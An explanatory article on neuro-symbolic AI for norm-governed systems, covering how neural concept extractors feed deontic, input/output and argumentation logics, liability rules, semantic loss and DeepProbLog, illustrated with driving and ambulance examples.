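# Combining symbolic norms with neural perception: architectures and the problem of keeping the two layers aligned

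## What are the two layers, and why combine them?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with knowledge that people write down as explicit symbols, usually logical formulas. In one branch of the field, this knowledge consists of norms, which are rules that make something obligatory, permitted or forbidden, sometimes only under certain conditions. Traffic codes, hospital confidentiality policies and liability law consist largely of norms. Researchers who write norms for machines often use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Applying a norm requires knowing the relevant facts, and when the input is camera images, sensor readings or free text, designers use a neural network to determine which facts hold.

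The standard example comes from driving. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, cut a real dataset of dashcam images down to the following task. A neural network takes in one image and computes how probable it is that the image contains a red light, a pedestrian or a green light. A written rule then settles what the car does: it must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise it may go. In logical notation the rule is

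(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

where ∨ stands for "or" and ⇔ for "if and only if".

Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, and a concept as any object, collection of objects or abstract idea that an agent can learn and represent. People who build systems like the one in the car use "concept" more narrowly, to mean a named property, such as "pedestrian", that the network predicts and the rules use. The concept extractor is the network that maps the image to concepts. The inference layer derives the decision from those concepts and the written rules. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the things in the world that it should stand for. The symbol "pedestrian" is correctly grounded if the network predicts it to be true exactly when a pedestrian is in view.

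For one image, the extractor might output probabilities of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. A probabilistic inference layer then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts for which the rule requires a stop. If the concepts are independent, the chance that the image contains neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets a probability of 0.92. Developers usually train the whole system on final decisions alone, because having people label every light and pedestrian in every image is expensive. The network therefore gets no direct feedback on whether it recognized a light or a pedestrian correctly, only on whether the car should have stopped.

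### What each layer does well and badly

An engineer, a regulator or the victim of an accident can read a norm written as a formula, object to it and have it changed without anyone retraining the network. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) design an architecture around this property in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Their example is an AI therapist, and they want people with a stake in its conduct to be able to understand, contest and refine the reasons it acts on.

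An explicit layer can also enforce a norm, which training alone cannot do. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes enforcement from a penalty during training. The penalty encourages compliance, but violations can still be traded off against other training objectives, and compliance on the next image is not guaranteed. A symbolic layer applied when a decision is made can check each proposed action against the formula and block the ones that violate it.

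The formula cannot process an image. "Pedestrian" is a very complicated function of pixel values that no one can write out by hand. Written norms also have problems beyond perception. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) observes that methods based on explicit norms are transparent and good at deduction but often work poorly in large, uncertain and continuous environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and sometimes every option breaks a rule. Jahn and colleagues add that such methods typically need a complete and correct set of rules in advance, which hardly anyone can supply for a general-purpose system.

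Networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They learn from examples what nobody could specify, and they cope with noisy input. But as Alcaraz notes, there is no guarantee of what exactly they have learned, such as whether an agent favours one norm over another when the two conflict, or whether it would break one deliberately. Good past behaviour does not provide that guarantee. The psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrates this in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) with a thermostat. An observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it only behaves in accordance with the rule, which appears nowhere inside it. Similarly, the past behaviour of a network that has learned to brake at red lights fits many different rules, and only new cases will distinguish them.

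The case for combining the two layers is older than deep learning. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work with many specialised agents, traces it to Marvin Minsky's 1991 argument that symbolic and connectionist (neural-network) methods each succeed where the other fails. The combined system can still fail when a wrong fact passes between the layers, even if the rule is sound.

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows how a wrong fact can lead to a wrong action. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a driverless Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. A person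 supplied the wrong fact, so the incident is not evidence about neural networks, and it doesn't show how Waymo's software represents traffic law. But the prompt suggests that the system was checking the relevant fact, and the car acted on the answer. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations in November 2026.

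### The coordination problem

The coordination problem is the difficulty of making the symbols in the rules and the concepts in the network mean the same thing, and of keeping them matched over time. Marra and colleagues call this goal "semantic alignment" and treat every guarantee as conditional on it. Suppose an engineer proves that the car always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true. The proof protects people on the road only if the variable is true when they are there and the formula captures what its author wanted. Explanations have the same limit. A trace of the inference layer faithfully shows how the decision followed from the symbols, but not how the network arrived at them.

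The two layers can become misaligned in four ways. A symbol may have the wrong meaning, the vocabulary may be too coarse or too fine for the norm, perception may produce a graded value where the rule needs a yes or no, and the norms may change after training.

The car's network can easily learn the wrong meaning for a symbol. A red light and a pedestrian both lead to "stop", so a network whose "red light" output also fires for pedestrians still gets every training decision right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. If the car stopped for a pedestrian where there was no red light, a driver who asked why would be told that there was one. Marconato and colleagues point out that people tend to overlook this possibility because in ordinary logic programming a symbol's name and its meaning match by construction. In the car, a network supplies the facts, and "pedestrian" is a label someone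 has attached to one of its outputs.

Even correctly grounded symbols may be the wrong ones for the norm. The duty in Austin depended on whether the bus's signals were active, and a network with only the concept "bus" could not have supplied that fact, however accurate it was. Symbols can also be too detailed. If a network distinguishes adults, children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, somebody has to decide which of them count as pedestrians before the rule can apply. That decision is itself a constitutive rule, a rule under which one fact counts as another in a given context.

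Actions raise the same question as percepts. Jahn and colleagues describe an "interface challenge" between norms, which concern types of action such as assessing a patient's risk of self-harm, and language models, which produce one fragment of text after another. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. The norm against murder applies under the last description, so a system that records only finger movements cannot apply it.

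Graded percepts are a problem because the rule requires a pedestrian to be either present or absent, while the extractor outputs 0.2. The simplest remedy is to round each concept at 0.5, but this can be a serious mistake. Suppose the red-light figure in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.9, with the pedestrian still at 0.2. After rounding, the scene contains neither, and the car may go. Yet on the network's own figures, again assuming independence, the chance that there is something to stop for is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Carrying the probabilities through to the decision keeps this information, provided that the numbers really behave as probabilities. Marra and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. A generic network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events may combine them in some way other than multiplication, and forcing its output to lie between 0 and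 1 does not fix the error.

Norms also change, and one reason for writing them down was to make them easy to change. Suppose the car becomes an emergency vehicle, and its owner adds a one-line exception that lets it proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Under the old rule, nothing depended on telling pedestrians from red lights, so training never tested whether the network could. If the network has been reporting pedestrians as red lights, the exception will apply in an emergency even when a pedestrian is on the road, and the car will drive at that person. The network may also never have learned to detect an emergency. A symbolic layer is therefore easy to modify only to the extent that the network's concepts already support the distinctions the new rule needs.

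### Where the problem comes from

Harnad was writing mainly about minds. He criticized the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, based only on their shape. He asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters using only other characters, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. A purely symbolic system is in the same position, and the symbol grounding problem is how its symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on the people who interpret them. Defenders of the theory replied that the system only needs to be connected to the world in the right way, but Harnad thought that working out how to make that connection was almost the entire problem.

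He proposed using neural networks to connect symbols to perception. A network would learn from sensory input and feedback about names which features reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and the name "horse" would be attached to the resulting detector. Once "horse" and "stripes" were connected to perception in this way, a symbolic description could define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one. The concept extractor and the inference layer divide the work in a similar way.

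Designers of norm-governed systems need less than Harnad did: the network and whoever wrote the rule must apply the word "pedestrian" to the same things, but it hardly matters whether the word means anything to the car. Harnad's behavioural test is still useful to them, because a system passes only if it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A car that always brakes when it should would still fail the test if it identified pedestrians as red lights.

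Computer scientists had meanwhile been working on getting rules into networks. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, Garcez and colleagues, 2017) dates the effort to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 model of the neuron was arguably the first neural-symbolic system. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, one for "red light" and one for "pedestrian", each 0 or 1. If it fires when the sum reaches 1, it computes "red light or pedestrian"; if it fires only when the sum reaches 2, it computes "red light and pedestrian". KBANN, an influential system of the 1990s, built sets of if-then rules out of such units and then adjusted them by training on examples. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) recounts that KBANN's successor, CILP, extended the method to recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, and came with theorems on which logic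 programs a network can represent. The full cycle was to translate the rules into the network, train it, run it, and extract rules from it again.

Grounding was not much of a problem for these early systems because their input units typically already stood for named propositions. Besold and colleagues expected this to change, and listed among the open questions how to move from symbols "denoting an idealised reality" to the real-valued vectors that sensors produce. There are proofs that a given network has a symbolic counterpart, but they do not show how to find it.

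This history has produced two broad remedies. One is a shared representational space, in which designers encode the symbols as vectors and matrices so that training can adjust them together with the network's image processing. The other is a separate module for the norms, which receives concepts through a defined interface and judges or restricts what the learned component proposes. *GURU* describes this as giving the two components different authority instead of blending them into a single decision.

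Harnad rejected an autonomous symbolic module because symbols developed apart from perception have nothing to fix their meaning. He called the expectation that symbols from above would somehow meet perception from below "hopelessly modular". Jahn and colleagues want a separate symbolic layer because people cannot inspect or contest norms that have been absorbed into a single learned policy. The two arguments are compatible, but neither settles the design alone, because a module can be open to inspection and still use symbols that mean the wrong thing.

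## How are obligations, exceptions and liability written as symbols?

The stopping rule for the dashcam car, (pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop, is an ordinary logical formula, so it is false if a pedestrian is in view and the car drives on. A program that stores both the formula and those facts holds a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. People would instead say that the car broke the rule and that the rule still applies. To express that in symbols, a notation has to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen.

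### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic puts an operator in front of a statement. Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that p is permitted, and Fp that p is forbidden. With ¬ for "not", the usual equivalences are

Pp ⇔ ¬O¬p

Fp ⇔ O¬p

so an act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it, and forbidden when there is one. "O stop" and "¬stop" can hold together, and when they do, the car is in violation.

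Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition. Makinson and van der Torre (2003) call it negative permission in *What is Input/Output Logic?* and contrast it with positive permission, which a code grants explicitly or by implication. A traffic code that never mentions driverless cars in bus lanes permits them there only in the negative sense. Exceptions usually need positive permission, because they have to override a prohibition that would otherwise apply.

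Most norms also have a condition. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory given q, as in O(stop | red light). The notation uses a vertical bar because the ordinary logical symbol for "if", →, is not enough, as a puzzle about people who fail in their duty shows.

### Chisholm's puzzle

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone has violated another obligation. Apologies, fines and compensation all belong here. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case with four sentences:

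1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. With g for going and t for telling, the natural translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. In this system, if g and g → t are both obligatory, then t is too, so sentences 1 and 2 give Ot. Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t. Together, these results contradict the system's axiom D, under which nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

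The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the obvious repairs do not work well. Without axiom D, a single conflict of duties still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting sentence 2 as g → Ot makes it follow from the mere fact that Jones stays at home, since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Rewriting sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) makes it follow from sentence 1. Standard deontic logic also produces a "pragmatic oddity" in a version of the puzzle about a broken promise, where it yields an obligation to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid these results by separating ideal from actual obligations. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

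Dyadic deontic logics treat O(p | q) as a single unit with its own meaning. As van der Torre, Parent and Sun explain in *Dyadic Standard Deontic Logic*, the logician ranks possible situations from best to worst, and O(p | q) is true when p holds in all the best situations where q holds. For Jones the ranking is

goes and tells > goes without telling > neither goes nor tells > tells without going

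He goes in the best situation overall, so Og is true. He tells them in the best situation where he goes, and he keeps quiet in the best situation where he stays at home. All three norms are therefore true, and none of them contradicts his staying at home.

The drawback is that O(¬t | ¬g) and ¬g no longer imply the plain obligation O¬t. That inference also requires that Jones's not going be settled, which is reasonable, because as long as he can still go, he ought to go and say he is coming. But a machine that has to act then needs information about which facts are settled, and a camera image does not contain it.

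Dyadic logics can also represent exceptions, since an obligation under condition q need not survive when a further condition is added. For example, a speed limit may lapse for an ambulance on an emergency call. But in the system that van der Torre and colleagues present, an obligation still holds in any further circumstance that is itself permitted. If the limit lapses for ambulances on call, the system therefore implies that there ought to be no ambulances on call. This is tolerable for emergencies, which an ideal world would lack, but an exception for taxis would likewise make taxis forbidden. The problem arises because the ranking orders situations by how good they are, and a situation that falls under an exception need not be a bad one.

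### Ranking the rules: defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic ranks rules instead of situations. A defeasible rule holds by default but gives way to an exception or a stronger rule. Let "emergency" mean that the vehicle is an ambulance on an emergency call, and read ⇒ as "normally":

r1: road ⇒ F speeding

r2: road, emergency ⇒ P speeding

r3: road, emergency, pedestrian ⇒ F speeding

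with r3 stronger than r2, and r2 stronger than r1. A conclusion stands if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger one. On an ordinary drive only r1 applies, and speeding is forbidden. During an emergency call r2 overrides r1, and speeding is permitted. If a pedestrian is on the road as well, r3 overrides r2, and speeding is forbidden again.

Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, build such a ranking into the rules by letting the weaker rule apply only when the facts that trigger the stronger one are not known to hold. Rule r1 becomes "road, not emergency ⇒ F speeding", and r2 becomes "road, emergency, not pedestrian ⇒ P speeding". Here "not" means negation as failure, so "not emergency" is true whenever the system cannot derive an emergency, even if there is one. By contrast, ¬emergency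 would require information that there is no emergency.

When a neural network supplies the facts, negation as failure treats anything the network misses as false. The consequences depend on the rule. If the network misses the emergency, the speed limit stays in force and the ambulance arrives late. If it misses the pedestrian, r2 applies and the ambulance may speed towards them.

### Norms without truth values: input/output logic

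Makinson and van der Torre have a more basic objection to deontic logic. One can obey, break or criticise a norm, but it makes no sense to call it true or false, yet the usual systems negate and combine norms as if they were statements. In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under it. Logic prepares the facts that go into the set of norms and unpacks the obligations that come out, a role they call "secretarial assistant".

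The simplest version has the formula

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

where N is the set of norms, A is the set of facts, and Cn adds everything that follows logically. Reading from the inside out, one takes the facts and their consequences, collects the requirement of every norm whose condition is among them, and adds what follows from those requirements. Suppose the only norm is (road, ¬speeding) and the facts are "road" and "speeding". The output contains ¬speeding. Since the facts and the obligations are in separate lists, there is no contradiction, and a violation is simply a fact whose negation appears in the output.

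Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, also sets out three stronger operators. Suppose a camera system can tell that there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead, but not which, and the norms are (red light, stop) and (pedestrian, stop). The basic formula gives no obligation to stop, because neither condition is established by itself. The operator out₂ does give one, because it reasons by cases. The operator out₃ feeds obligations back in as if they were facts, so one duty can trigger another, and out₄ does both. The choice of operator therefore partly determines how the system handles incomplete perception.

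The norm (road, ¬speeding) applies in every situation that includes a road, so the exception for ambulances has to be added. Besold and colleagues, who compile such codes into neural networks, give a permission priority over the obligations it contradicts. Adding the permission (emergency, speeding) changes the speed limit to (road ∧ not emergency, ¬speeding). During an emergency call, the output then contains no obligation about speed, and speeding is permitted because nothing forbids it.

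For contrary-to-duty cases, Makinson and van der Torre add constraints. The reasoner keeps only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Steen applies this to Chisholm's case, where the norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), with ⊤ a condition that always holds, and the fact is ¬g. Without constraints, out₃ produces g, feeds it back in to get t, and also gets ¬t from the fact. With constraints, the reasoner drops the norm requiring Jones to go and keeps the other two. The output is then ¬t, meaning that he ought not to tell them he is coming.

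*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces the constraint to Bengt Hansson's view that the input is settled. What has happened cannot be undone, and nobody ought to do the impossible. This assumption is dangerous for a moving car. If "speeding" is in the input and the reasoner treats it as settled, it drops the speed limit for conflicting with the facts, and nothing in the output requires the car to slow down. Makinson and van der Torre suggested that the constraint may be right for facts that cannot be changed but wrong for facts that can.

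Makinson and van der Torre also found that the result depends on how the drafter words the norms. In an example adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog and the first norm is written as a single pair, the output requires a fence and a sign. If the drafter splits that norm into "no fence" and "no dog", which together mean the same, two rival sets of norms survive, one forbidding the fence and the other requiring the fence and the sign. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets support, and so requires neither a fence nor a sign. They leave open whether this sensitivity is desirable. For a regulator it seems to be a problem, since an editorial change with no legal meaning can remove a safety duty.

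Practical use is still limited. The DAPRECO knowledge base encodes much of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in a richer variant of input/output logic. But according to Steen, there are few automated reasoners for these logics, and he knew of no earlier one for constrained input/output logic. Constrained reasoning is also computationally harder than unconstrained reasoning in the worst case.

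Exceptions and violations can look alike in the output. The speed limit disappears when an ambulance is on call, and also when a constrained reasoner is given the fact that an ordinary car is speeding. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) notes that the same case can be read either way, that the two readings require opposite priorities between the norms, and that a mechanism for handling both is still needed. The difference determines liability, because a driver covered by an exception has breached nothing. A system that has to record violations must therefore compare the facts with the full set of norms before it discards any of them.

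### Attack and defence: argumentation frameworks

Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation represents exceptions as a dispute. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation saying which argument attacks which, and it ignores what the arguments are about. The ambulance example needs three:

- a: the speed limit applies
- b: the vehicle is an ambulance on an emergency call
- c: a pedestrian is on the road

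A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. For example, if b is the only attacker of a, and c attacks b, then the set {c} defends a. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.

Computing the grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. Here that is only c, so c is in. Because c attacks b, b is out, and because b is the only attacker of a, a is in. The grounded extension is {a, c}, and the speed limit applies. If there is no pedestrian, the graph does not contain c and nothing attacks b. The grounded extension is then {b}, and the exception defeats the speed limit.

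The method is fast, since its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph, and a person can follow it on paper. But it does not resolve ties. If b also attacked c, because the ambulance service insisted that emergencies come first, b and c would block each other and the grounded extension would be empty. Alcaraz, who uses such graphs to judge a learning agent, breaks ties by ranking the stakeholders who put the arguments forward. If the norm's status is still undecided, he treats the norm as rejected, so failing to comply with it is not a violation. A designer who cared more about protecting pedestrians than about avoiding false alarms might well treat it as accepted instead.

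### Constitutive rules

These formalisms all take facts such as "emergency" or "speeding" as given. Regulative norms oblige, permit or forbid, and they operate on facts supplied by constitutive rules, such as a rule that defines who counts as a pedestrian. Alcaraz follows the philosopher John Searle in distinguishing brute facts from institutional facts. If someone takes an item and leaves the shop without paying, that is a brute fact. It becomes an institutional fact that the person stole the item only because, under a rule, the behaviour counts as theft. The rule can include a context, such as the condition that the person is not the shop's manager.

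The constitutive rule C(A, B | Y) means that A counts as B in context Y. A program starts with the brute facts, adds whatever they count as, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a driverless taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. A norm forbids stopping on the road, but the argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks that norm. Under a constitutive rule, however, a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces counts as "parking spot near", which is an argument against the taxi exception. The norm therefore applies again, and the taxi has violated it.

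Somebody had to choose 40 metres and ten spaces. With a limit of 30 metres, the same taxi might have done nothing wrong, even with the same norm and the same camera. Alcaraz advises designers to avoid long chains of constitutive rules and to have the perception stage produce many simple facts, so that each argument is only one step away from them. This is workable for parking, but liability needs more steps.

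### A liability rule

The details vary between legal systems, but a simple rule for fault-based liability can look like this:

duty ∧ breach ∧ harm ∧ causation ∧ fault → liable

Liability can be written as the rule duty ∧ breach ∧ harm ∧ causation ∧ mental_state → liable. The defendant is liable if they owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the victim harm, and the defendant had the state of mind that the law requires, such as intention or negligence. Strict liability omits the last condition. The arrow works as a constitutive rule, meaning that the five facts together count as liability. Liability then triggers a contrary-to-duty obligation to compensate, written O(compensate | liable).

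Most of the five elements need rules of their own. In a speeding case, breach holds if the driver exceeded the speed limit while the limit was in force, so the program has to work out the exceptions before it can evaluate breach. Causation is commonly tested by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach, which is a question about a drive that never took place. For negligence, a drafter might write

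foreseeable risk ∧ ¬reasonable care → negligent

but this moves the difficulty into "foreseeable" and "reasonable", words that the law deliberately leaves open.

Suppose an ambulance on an emergency call hits a pedestrian whom its network failed to detect. Because c is missing from the argumentation graph, the exception defeats the speed limit. The speeding therefore doesn't count as a violation, so "breach" is false and the program cannot derive "liable". Until an investigator corrects the facts, this single perception error both makes the dangerous driving permissible and removes the ground for compensation.

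### Which atoms can a network supply?

Atoms are the basic statements that a formula does not break down further. These are the atoms in the examples, grouped by where their values could come from.

| Atoms | Possible source |
|---|---|
| pedestrian, red light, road, dog, fence, warning sign | A single camera image, if the network has learned the right concept |
| speeding, stop, parking spot near | Speed, map and parking data, compared with a threshold |
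| taxi, shop manager, ambulance on an emergency call | A register, a staff list or a dispatcher's log; paintwork and flashing lights are only clues |
| took an item, left without paying, went to help, told the neighbours, kept a promise, apologised, compensated | Video over time, payment records, or a text model reading messages and statements |
| harm | Medical reports read by a text model; a camera may show only the collision |
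| theft, duty, breach, liable | Constitutive rules applied to other atoms and to the norms in force |
| causation, foreseeable risk, reasonable care, negligent | Further rules, and a judgement about what would or should have happened |

Even in Alcaraz's taxi example, five of the nine facts follow directly from recorded data, without the camera: the taxi's speed, the type of area, the terrain, the type of vehicle and its service hours. He mentions classifiers and large language models as ways to extract facts from images or text, but warns that they are more expensive and harder to set up.

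When a text model answers whether a driver was negligent, it draws a legal conclusion. If the program accepts that answer as an atom, the network has applied the standard of care itself, where no one can read or contest the rule. To keep the standard in the symbolic layer, the designer has to ask the model for narrower facts, such as the driver's speed and whether the pedestrian was visible, and let the rules determine negligence from them.

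## How can a written rule change what a network learns?

A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit influences the next. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the output was from the right answer. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss. An engineer can introduce a written rule into this process by building it into the starting weights, adding it to the loss, attaching it as a final layer, or using it to generate the answers the network learns from. The choice determines whether the rule still constrains the network after training.

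### Norms as weights

CILP, the successor to KBANN, translates rules into a network before training starts, and gives each rule its own hidden unit between the inputs and the outputs. Take the speed limit with its exceptions, which forbids speeding on a road when there is no emergency, and also when there is an emergency but a pedestrian is on the road. In simplified form, the translation goes like this:

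1. Create an input unit for each of "road", "emergency" and "pedestrian", with the value 1 for true and 0 for false, and an output unit for "speeding forbidden".
2. For "road, not emergency", add a hidden unit with weight +1 from "road" and −1 from "emergency". It fires if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5.
3. For "road, emergency, pedestrian", add a hidden unit with weight +1 from each input, which fires if the sum exceeds 2.5.
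4. Connect both hidden units to the output unit, which fires if either of them does.

On an ordinary drive the sum in step 2 is 1, so speeding is forbidden. During an emergency that sum drops to 0 and the output unit stays off, unless there is also a pedestrian. The sum in step 3 then reaches 3. An abrupt threshold has no useful gradient, so CILP replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve and uses weights large enough to keep true and false clearly apart. The network can then learn from examples like any other.

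Besold and colleagues extend this method to input/output logic, for agents whose norms change. They observe that a neural network, like input/output logic, strictly fixes what can go in and what can come out, so it also keeps facts and obligations apart. They also argue that probability is unsuitable for handling uncertainty about changing norms, because a probabilistic model needs a fixed list of propositions and stable relations between them.

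Training can undo a rule that the engineer compiled into the network. Suppose a few misleading examples move the "emergency" weight from −1 to −0.4. During an emergency the sum in step 2 is now 0.6, so the hidden unit fires and the network loses the exception, applying the speed limit to ambulances. The engineer can freeze the weights, which preserves the rule but prevents further learning, or extract the rules again after training and compare them with the originals. CILP also needs a separate concept extractor to supply its facts, whereas the other three techniques use the rule to train the extractor.

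### A penalty for improbable compliance

The semantic loss measures how improbable it is, on the network's own figures, that the concepts satisfy a formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it, up to a constant factor, as

L(α, p) = −ln Σ P(x), summed over every combination x that satisfies α

where α is the formula, p is the list of probabilities from the network, and P(x) is the product of pᵢ for each concept that is true in x and 1 − pᵢ for each concept that is false.

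Suppose an image from the dashcam car is labelled "stop", and the extractor gives probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Three combinations justify stopping: both are present (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), only the red light is (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or only the pedestrian is (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Their probabilities again add up to 0.92, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083.

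The gradient shows what the network learns from this image:

red light: −(1 − 0.2) / 0.92 ≈ −0.87

pedestrian: −(1 − 0.9) / 0.92 ≈ −0.11

A negative gradient means that the loss falls as the probability rises, so training raises both probabilities. It raises "red light" eight times as strongly, but it also raises "pedestrian", even if nobody is on the road, because the label "stop" doesn't show which of the two was present. Images labelled "go" are more informative because the label implies that neither is present. Their loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.5, and the gradients are +10 for "red light" and +1.25 for "pedestrian", so training correctly lowers both probabilities.

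The imbalance between the two concepts also tends to reinforce itself. A network usually computes each probability by passing an unbounded score through an S-shaped curve. If we take the gradient with respect to these scores instead of the probabilities, the push on each score is proportional to the probability its concept already has, here 0.9 to 0.2. The concept that is already more probable therefore gets most of the credit for the stop. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) cites a related theorem by Zombori and colleagues for a simpler kind of model, which shows that when several labels are acceptable, training comes to favor a single one from among those that were most probable at the start. If the concept favored early on is the wrong one, the result can be a reasoning shortcut.

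Xu and colleagues derive semantic loss from a set of axioms and prove that it is the only function that satisfies them all, up to a constant factor. It follows that two logically equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss. Someone drafting norms therefore cannot change what the network learns by rewording a rule without changing its meaning, whereas in input/output logic such rewording could change the obligations. In methods based on fuzzy logic, such as Logic Tensor Networks, equivalent formulas can have different losses.

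The engineer adds the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss. The network can then learn from the rule even on unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78% without the rule to 98% with it.

Xu and colleagues' harder experiments show that a penalty makes a network follow a rule more often but doesn't guarantee that it will. In one experiment, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing, and the rule required the output to be an unbroken path. Training with the rule raised the share of test outputs that satisfied it from 7% to 70%, and the share that were exactly right from 6% to 29%. In the other, a network had to predict how people would rank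 four kinds of sushi, and valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. The researchers deliberately chose simple networks and difficult constraints, so these rates don't predict how a modern driving system would do. But the trained networks still broke the rule in 30% and 45% of test cases. Nothing prevented these violations, because the rule isn't applied after training. In the version for concepts that Marconato and colleagues describe, one network outputs both the concepts and the decision, and at test time it could report a red light and still choose "go".

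### The rule as a final layer

DeepProbLog keeps the rule in place after training. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, build it on ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. Their addition is the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. Once the network has processed the dashcam image, the program for the car is

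0.9 :: red_light.

0.2 :: pedestrian.

stop :- red_light.

stop :- pedestrian.

where ":-" means "if". To find the probability of "stop", DeepProbLog proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the rules and facts that bear on "stop" and leaves out the rest, such as the green light.
2. It runs the network on the image and fills in the probabilities.
3. It turns the rules into a single formula, red light ∨ pedestrian.
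4. It compiles the formula into a circuit whose alternatives never overlap, for example red light ∨ (¬red light ∧ pedestrian).
5. It replaces "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

Without step 4, the last step would have produced 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability. The order matters less than it seems, because the circuit depends on the rules and not on the image. The same circuit also gives the gradient, which training passes back into the network. If the engineer trains on −ln P(stop), the loss and gradient for this image are identical to those of the semantic loss. The concepts therefore receive the same ambiguous signal, and only the behaviour at test time differs.

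This scheme can also handle rules with exceptions, because ProbLog includes negation as failure. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to an emergency and 0.2 to a pedestrian. Speeding is forbidden if there is no emergency, or if there is both an emergency and a pedestrian, so the probability that it is forbidden is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Norms also tend to be about every pedestrian or any vehicle. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that DeepProbLog has an advantage here because it uses first-order logic, which can state a rule once for all objects, while the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which needs a separate formula for each object.

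In the best-known test of DeepProbLog, which did not involve norms, Manhaeve and colleagues gave it the definition of addition as a rule and trained it on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. After 30,000 pairs it predicted sums with 97% accuracy, against 93% for an ordinary network. After 300 pairs the figures were 67% and 24%, although DeepProbLog's result varied a great deal between runs. With the rule, DeepProbLog had to learn to recognise only ten digits, while the ordinary network had to learn a hundred combinations of them. The same digit recogniser then added two-digit numbers without further training, about as accurately as one trained for that task (93% against 95%).

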